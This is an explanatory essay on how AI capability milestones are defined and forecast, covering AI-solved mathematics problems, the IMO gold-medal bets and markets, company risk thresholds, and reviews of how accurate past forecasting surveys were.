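When an AI tries whole lists of problems, the ones it solves are also a biased sample. OpenAI's October release solved 372 problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that this was under 10% of those the AI received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. The solved problems probably include many that were easier than their reputation suggested, just as adversarial filtering leaves problems that are unusually hard for a particular model. A list of AI's successes is therefore good evidence of what it can do, but not of how likely it is to solve the next famous problem.

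Hindsight also distorts judgements of difficulty. Once people have seen a solution, they find it hard to remember how many other approaches looked equally promising. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Later simplifications add to the temptation. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading only small parts of them. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. A student who sees only Dinur's version may underestimate how hard the theorem was to prove.

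Experts can reduce this bias by writing down their expectations in advance and by separating surprise at an answer from surprise that anyone could prove it. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, draws this distinction for one result in the October release, a better lower bound on how long a list of coloured numbers must be to guarantee a certain pattern. Gasarch was surprised that the bound had been proved, but not by the bound itself. With the unit distance conjecture, the answer itself was a surprise.

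### A record set with an existing technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows why the method matters as well as the result. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in whole numbers or fractions needed, along with a finite set of others, to generate all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

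Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record had risen by only one by the summer of 2026. AI-assisted searches then raised it from 29 to at least 32 between August and November. This was an enormous leap judged by how long the old record had stood, but the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The new curves are real discoveries, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can invent a method than the Unique Games proof is.

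Litt says that problems about breaking records can only be judged in retrospect, when mathematicians can see whether the solution used a new idea or just more computing power. Epoch AI counts such a problem as solved when a model first breaks the record. It doesn't count further improvements, because people will have put much less effort into beating the new record than the old one.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

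Experts can also disagree about an open problem even when they have seen the same evidence. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which forecasting surveys have used as a milestone for AI. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group.

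Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method exists for problems like this one. They disagree about how close anyone is to proving it.

On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was "not far". Two results from that week had particularly impressed him. OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. This means that no reasonably sized, formula-like procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. OpenAI had also proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4, and that no method can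 do better. Aaronson had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Eight days later, Fortnow repeated an old prediction in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. Fortnow sees no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

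Fortnow's argument is weaker than it was a year ago. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also had to rule out infinitely many procedures, so that requirement alone doesn't put a proof out of reach. Fortnow wrote in November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The strange code in the Unique Games proof suggests that AI can come up with some new techniques. He also admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

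But Aaronson's evidence comes from a more restricted setting, in which procedures can only add and multiply. Such procedures are much easier to analyse than arbitrary computer programs, and a warm-up problem may need none of the ideas that the main problem does. Even for the permanent, the new lower bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses. The results are good reason to raise estimates of the chance of a proof in the next few years, but they don't show how much work remains.

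A reader named Patrick commented on Fortnow's post that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. Anyone who is sure that AI won't find a proof should then be equally sure that people wouldn't find one in several centuries. Fortnow could accept that and still expect to be right, but he would be making a much bolder claim than someone who only doubts today's models. His prediction is also easier to test than Aaronson's, because a proof published in Fortnow's lifetime would show that he was wrong, while Aaronson's "not far" sets no deadline.

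## How a capability milestone is worded so that it can be settled

A deadline would make Aaronson's "not far" easier to test, but people could still disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. Anyone who bets on a milestone, or promises to act when an AI system reaches it, needs to settle seven things beforehand. The table applies them to "an AI wins gold at the IMO".

| What to fix | A question that the bare wording leaves open |
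|---|---|
| System | Does a company's private model count? |
| Task | Must the AI solve this year's problems, or will an old paper do? |
| Human comparison | Which year's gold cutoff applies, and does partial credit count? |
| Conditions | How much time and computing power may the AI use, with which tools and how many attempts? |
| Evidence | Must the company publish the proofs and its methods? |
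| Judge | Who decides whether a proof is complete? |
| Date | Must the system exist before the exam, or only by the end of the year? |

The gold cutoff changes from year to year, and a one-point difference can change how many problems an AI must solve. Without partial credit, it needs four complete solutions if the cutoff is 28 and five if it is 29.

A time limit means little for a machine unless its computing power is also limited. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the full version of Tao's comparison, in which the team leader who gives the students extra help can also quietly withdraw the team if no solution is good enough, so the public hears only about successes. The post replies that these details matter mainly for comparing AI systems with one another, since nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of this help. That is a good answer for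 someone who wants to know roughly how capable AI is, but not for two people who have bet on a particular result.

Some conditions may be impossible to settle with the available evidence. The Australian newsletter The Sizzle quotes the IMO's president as saying that the organisation can't validate the AI systems' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people helped. A bet that restricts computing or human help therefore has to rely on the company's word.

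### The IMO Grand Challenge

In September 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019) announced a contest to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, one of the contest's founders, told Quanta Magazine that he saw IMO problems as the hardest kind that smart people can learn to solve fairly reliably.

The proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge cover most of the seven elements. The AI receives each problem in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, and must answer in Lean. The Lean checker must be able to verify each proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a contestant's solution. The AI gets no partial credit. It has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems and can't use the internet, but it may use unlimited computing power. Before the first day of the exam, its developers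 must release it as open-source software that others can easily run.

Using Lean removes most arguments about marking, because a program is the judge. The open-source rule makes the result easy to check and stops developers from adjusting the system after seeing the problems. A commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* notes that without such a rule, outsiders would be taking the developer's word for it. (On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.)

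But the rule also makes the outcome depend on business decisions. If a company built a system good enough for gold but kept it private, the challenge would remain unmet. Yudkowsky called the requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" for this reason.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the IMO Grand Challenge in November 2021. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their final estimates. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the IMO would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Yudkowsky gave the same outcome at least a 16% chance.

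This left many details open. Christiano later filled them in on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. He kept the Grand Challenge's ban on partial credit but accepted proofs in ordinary language as well as formal ones. He did not require the AI to be open-source. A company could mark its own proofs as long as its conclusion looked defensible to him. If the marking was seriously uncertain, he would estimate the probability of full marks, assuming a capable team leader argued the AI's case.

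"Built before the IMO" meant the software was written, the computers existed and someone had chosen which version to run. A company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts of 4.5 hours each and report the best one. If each attempt had a 3% chance of gold, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one gold 95% of the time. But a single system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and choose between them automatically, because that would count as one attempt.

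Christiano had a rule for companies that reported how long they spent on the problems they solved, but not on the ones they failed. He would assume the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. If it solved one of three problems almost instantly, it would have 2.25 hours for each of the other two, and a solution that took longer would not count.

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it would be problem 3.

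The 2024 olympiad exposed a weakness in this rule. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so it would have failed Christiano's test even if it had kept to the time limit. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, which neither gold-medal system solved.

Commenters on the bet had warned that a problem's position on the paper might be a poor guide to how hard it was for a machine. One noted that problem 3 from 2005 has a one-line formal proof if someone has already written the right tool for Lean. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, said that a specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without being remotely able to solve its hardest problem. The systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 also did so without solving the hardest problem, although they were language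 models rather than collections of special tools.

### The quarrel over "by the end of 2025"

Yudkowsky referred to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the IMO, which takes place in July. A system finished in November 2025 that solved that summer's problems would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher figure if they could try any past olympiad at any time. That last version is easier because the AI gets many more papers to try, and people have published solutions to all of them. Christiano preferred the July deadline because it was more precise and nobody would have to judge whether someone had tuned a system to known problems. But he admitted that it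 wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a result from late 2025, and said that in that case the two of them hadn't been predicting the same event.

The Manifold market had the same ambiguity. In July 2024 its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so a claim by Yudkowsky alone might have settled it.

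In the end they didn't have to settle the question. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025, and the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation. His concession was good evidence that the terms had been met, because he lost credit by making it.

### Different verdicts on the same olympiad

Other people set different terms for the same milestone. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* required that some people outside the developer could use the system before the competition. It resolved to no on 29 July 2025 because the winning models were private and public models did much worse.

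One trader objected that researchers had published gold-level solutions from a public model. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Once the answers are public, the people writing the instructions can steer a model towards them, even without meaning to, and in the extreme case could paste in the solutions and ask the model to repeat them. The creator offered to pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won if the same instructions and models got gold or close to it in 2026. The new problems would test whether the method worked without knowledge of the answers.

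The judge named for a market can matter more than the market's headline. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market with about $1 million in trading, was a bet on whether "any AI" would win gold, with the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the authorities for the answer. The AIMO Prize is a $10 million fund whose sponsor, XTX Markets, offers $5 million to the first AI to reach gold standard in a competition the prize has approved. Winners must also share their work publicly. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two bodies.

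OpenAI's and Google's systems did not meet the Grand Challenge's rules, because both wrote their proofs in English and neither was open-source. They had not won the AIMO Prize either.

| Wording | What it required of the system | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | Built before the IMO | Yes |
| Manifold's public-access market | Outsiders could already use it | No |
| The $1 million market | Success in the Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Last listed trades valued "no" at 99.9 cents in the dollar |

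Someone who read only the headline of the $1 million market could have bet on yes, seen two companies announce gold, and still held a nearly worthless contract.

### Why the result was worth one bit

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their reputations as forecasters rather than money. The measure they used is the Bayes factor, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Yudkowsky had given the event a probability of 0.16 and Christiano 0.08, so the factor was

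0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favor Yudkowsky by odds of 2 to 1, giving him 67% of the weight. This doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, because log₂ 2 = 1.

If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Christiano had less to gain because both men thought that outcome likely. If Christiano's 8% was right, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 8% of the time and lose an eighth of a bit 92% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he would gain 0.05 bits on average. They would need many such bets to find out who was the better forecaster, and Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets.

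Yudkowsky gave his probability as "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher number and, when he didn't, scored him at exactly 16%. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have earned two bits if the gold medal was won and lost 0.44 bits if it wasn't.

One commenter thought even one bit was far too much, because neither man had studied the question carefully, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The calculation scores the two numbers correctly, but readers want to know whose general view of AI is better, and a quick guess about olympiad problems is weak evidence of that. A yes-or-no bet also discards information about timing, since gold in 2022 would have earned the same credit as gold in 2025 despite being much more surprising.

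### Milestones defined by an employer's preference

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks milestones that have no exam. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, the AI alone must get the coding done as fast as all the company's human coders together would without AI. It may use at most 5% of the company's computing power. Without this limit, a system might qualify even if it left too few chips for the company's experiments.

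The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This is easier to picture, but it isn't quite the same test. Employers also care about salaries, so a company might choose the AI even if it got slightly less done. Or the company might keep slower human engineers because it didn't trust the AI's code.

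A Superhuman AI Researcher needs both coding ability and research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Under the 2025 definition, it must qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, and it may use 1% of the company's computing power to do so. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

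The group's earlier definition of "Superhuman AI Researcher" was much harder to meet. It also required the AI to match 30 times as many of those top researchers, each working 30 times as fast. Anyone comparing an old forecast with a new one has to check which definition each used.

These milestones can be met while people are still useful. The blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three stages. At adequacy, machines can make at least some progress in a field without people. At parity, removing the machines slows progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people speeds progress up, as in chess.

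If a company made 100 units of progress a month with people and AI together, 40 with AI alone and 39 with people alone, it would have reached parity, but it would still lose 60% of its output by firing everyone. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone for coding, so a company could reach it and still have good reason to keep its engineers. The blog Planned Obsolescence had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. In this example, AI alone would have to make more than 75 units. The blog warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

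The main difficulty is that no company is likely to run the experiment. A company with good engineers and good AI will use both, and its managers can only offer an opinion about which they would give up. Forecasters therefore need something they can measure, and the AI Futures Project relies mainly on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The 2025 report discusses whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether the AI would need one of 100 years.

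METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the reliance on time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's model, a single setting controls whether successive doublings of the horizon become easier, and changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's researcher suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this setting, and would rather estimate how much AI speeds up the work. Kokotajlo would also prefer to extrapolate that speed-up if good data existed. That speed-up is closer to what the milestone describes, but it doesn't show what would happen if all the people left.

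### A milestone settled by one person's verdict

Another solution is to let a named person decide. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave this a 9% chance, while superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, gave it 1%.

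This wording makes the question easy to settle without anyone having to define general intelligence. But it asks for a forecast of Bostrom's behaviour as well as of AI. He might use a stricter definition than the forecaster, decline to comment or die before 2030. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by then, a 40% chance that Bostrom would affirm it if so, and a 1% chance that he would affirm it otherwise should answer

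0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.088,

or about 9%. The experts' 9% is therefore compatible with a considerably higher estimate of the chance of AGI itself. The question could be improved by asking Bostrom in advance what would persuade him and naming a substitute in case he couldn't answer.

### Risk thresholds that trigger duties

AI companies also set milestones for themselves in their safety policies, where they name dangerous abilities and the precautions they will take once a model has them. The company usually writes the definition, runs the tests and announces the result, so an outsider who forecasts when a model will reach a milestone is partly predicting what the company will say.

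OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, including the ability to persuade people. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median participant gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI removed the category that April, so the question could not be settled, however persuasive models became. The survey's organisers could have avoided this by specifying that independent judges would apply the old definition if OpenAI dropped the category.

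A different problem arises when a definition can be met in either of two ways, because the easier one sets the threshold. Under the framework, a model was high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that new threats would be hard for a model, and the median forecast was 30%. Epoch AI thinks they were right about new threats, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition, and the question resolved to yes.

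OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model qualified for that rating if it was able to do either of two things: find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and the model worked unaided. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating. But no defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The test is good evidence that the model can attack hardened systems by itself, but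 weaker evidence of how it would do against a company whose security staff were watching.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can be met by either an observed or an expected acceleration. In a securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting expected acceleration makes sense because, if precautions take months to prepare, a company that waits until it can measure the acceleration may start too late. But outsiders can check an observed acceleration against records of past progress, while an expectation depends on the company's own forecasts.

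METR, which had access to internal data, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether the models of the time had already met the threshold.

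METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the estimated doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. On these central estimates, the answer to "Has Anthropic's pace of progress doubled?" is yes, but it would be no if the question were "Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress?"

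## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Since 2022, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI milestones, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics and coding. One survey of AI enthusiasts was close on most questions, and one well-known scenario overestimated the pace.

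### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

Some of the questions were about three AI benchmarks (MATH for competition math problems, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for understanding long passages) and about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome.

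| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts' 8.6% for the IMO was close to Christiano's 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky.

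The last column contains Bayes factors for the hypothesis that the experts understood AI better. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent, and multiplying the factors together, which gives about 65, overstates the evidence. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the evidence is worth a factor of about two to four.

The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but that made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may have done better on AI partly because people tend to be optimistic about their own field, and optimism happened to be justified in AI. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

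Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so its success doesn't mean it would have worked for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat extending the trend.

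### Two dates for human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2016 survey, 352 researchers answered questions about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts after the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall.

The answers about human-level AI are much harder to interpret, because two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 participants. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their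 combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for automating all tasks. It should have been no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap between the two forecasts to deployment, on the grounds that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The surrounding questions are a more likely cause. People asked about full automation had first considered several specific occupations, including one they expected machines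 to take over last, which probably made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents named the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. Asking for a probability tends to produce later dates.

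Even the combined forecast involves judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then merges thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, redid this analysis, merging the answers to both questions, and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 55-year gap between those dates supports Adamczewski's warning against quoting a single median year.

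The next survey in the series, in December 2024, asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median forecast of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of one within the first 21 months. Most of the researchers were therefore badly wrong about this milestone, even though the 2016 group had done well on the 32 milestones it forecast.

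### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, a group called the AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had come through posts on X or the AI Digest's newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The participants were self-selected and expected fast progress, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done.

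| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
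| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, though the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it.

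The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Other leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5, might have scored higher.

Participants did worst on revenue. The survey gave them a partly outdated starting figure, since the companies' combined annualised revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

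Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of intervals that did contain it ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%, so as a group the participants judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Seven questions are a small test, though, because one unexpected result makes many people's intervals miss at once.

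People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will match human workers.

### A panel overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. These groups gave much the same answers, which is surprising because economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI.

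In the first surveys, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, helped somewhat by corrections to the answer key. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which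 was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

The panel's forecasts for later years will take longer to check. Asked to assume that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert gave 2050 as the date by which they would do so. The median expert also put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the date with an even chance is several years later.

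The other describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute at first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Readers objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who answered 23% could be certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute corrected the report.

### A scenario that was too fast

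*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It makes many numerical predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

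Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone the scenario puts two years away would take just over three. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's own forecast dates slightly earlier.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model behind the scenario predicted. But an error in the group's published graph made the curve too steep, and growth was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted.

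The overall figure also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories and averaged the category results, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider their method the better indicator. Because they are grading their own predictions, their use of the less flattering method makes their assessment easier to trust.

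A forecast is off by less when progress runs at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace than many forecasts of slower progress have been. For example, in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI reached 94% about 13 months later, so progress on that test was roughly four times as fast as he expected.

### How the groups compare

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared these and other forecasts in October 2026. He concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

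He judges his own forecasts by the same standard. In March 2025 he wrote an article describing what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. About three of its predictions were on track, and three or four were too slow. He later made five formal forecasts for LEAP. The results fell within his stated range for three of them, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

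This comparison is useful but informal. Todd chose which forecasts to count, and company leaders make many loosely worded statements that are hard to score. In December 2024, for instance, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Under Todd's rule of thumb, something predicted to happen in 12 months could take up to 36, so nobody could score Musk's prediction as wrong before the end of 2027.

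Progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, so anyone who is always optimistic about AI would have forecast well. This makes it hard to tell whether the accurate forecasters had insight or were just optimistic. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, so forecasters don't underestimate the pace of change on every kind of question.

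### Judging a test by how hard it feels

Some participants in the AI Digest survey gave reasons that explain the error on Cybench. Epoch AI found that several had ignored the benchmark's past scores and only described the tasks as very hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because these might suggest that a model was dangerous.

A model can do many OSWorld tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen. The more cautious forecasters had imagined how a person would do the tasks, and argued that a model would need to understand what was on the screen, which language models were bad at.

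Epoch AI's review describes its author's related mistake in the other direction, an overestimate of scores on FrontierMath. About a quarter of the benchmark's problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. If models could soon do most of the graduate-level problems, a score near 75% by the end of 2025 seemed reasonable. The result was 40.7%. The review correctly concludes that these levels don't cleanly separate what AI can and can't do, but it was written before Epoch AI discovered how many of the benchmark's reference answers were wrong. On the problems with correct reference answers, the best model was probably already solving between 61% and 71%, so the original estimate was closer than it seemed.

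### Averaging a slow trend with a fast one

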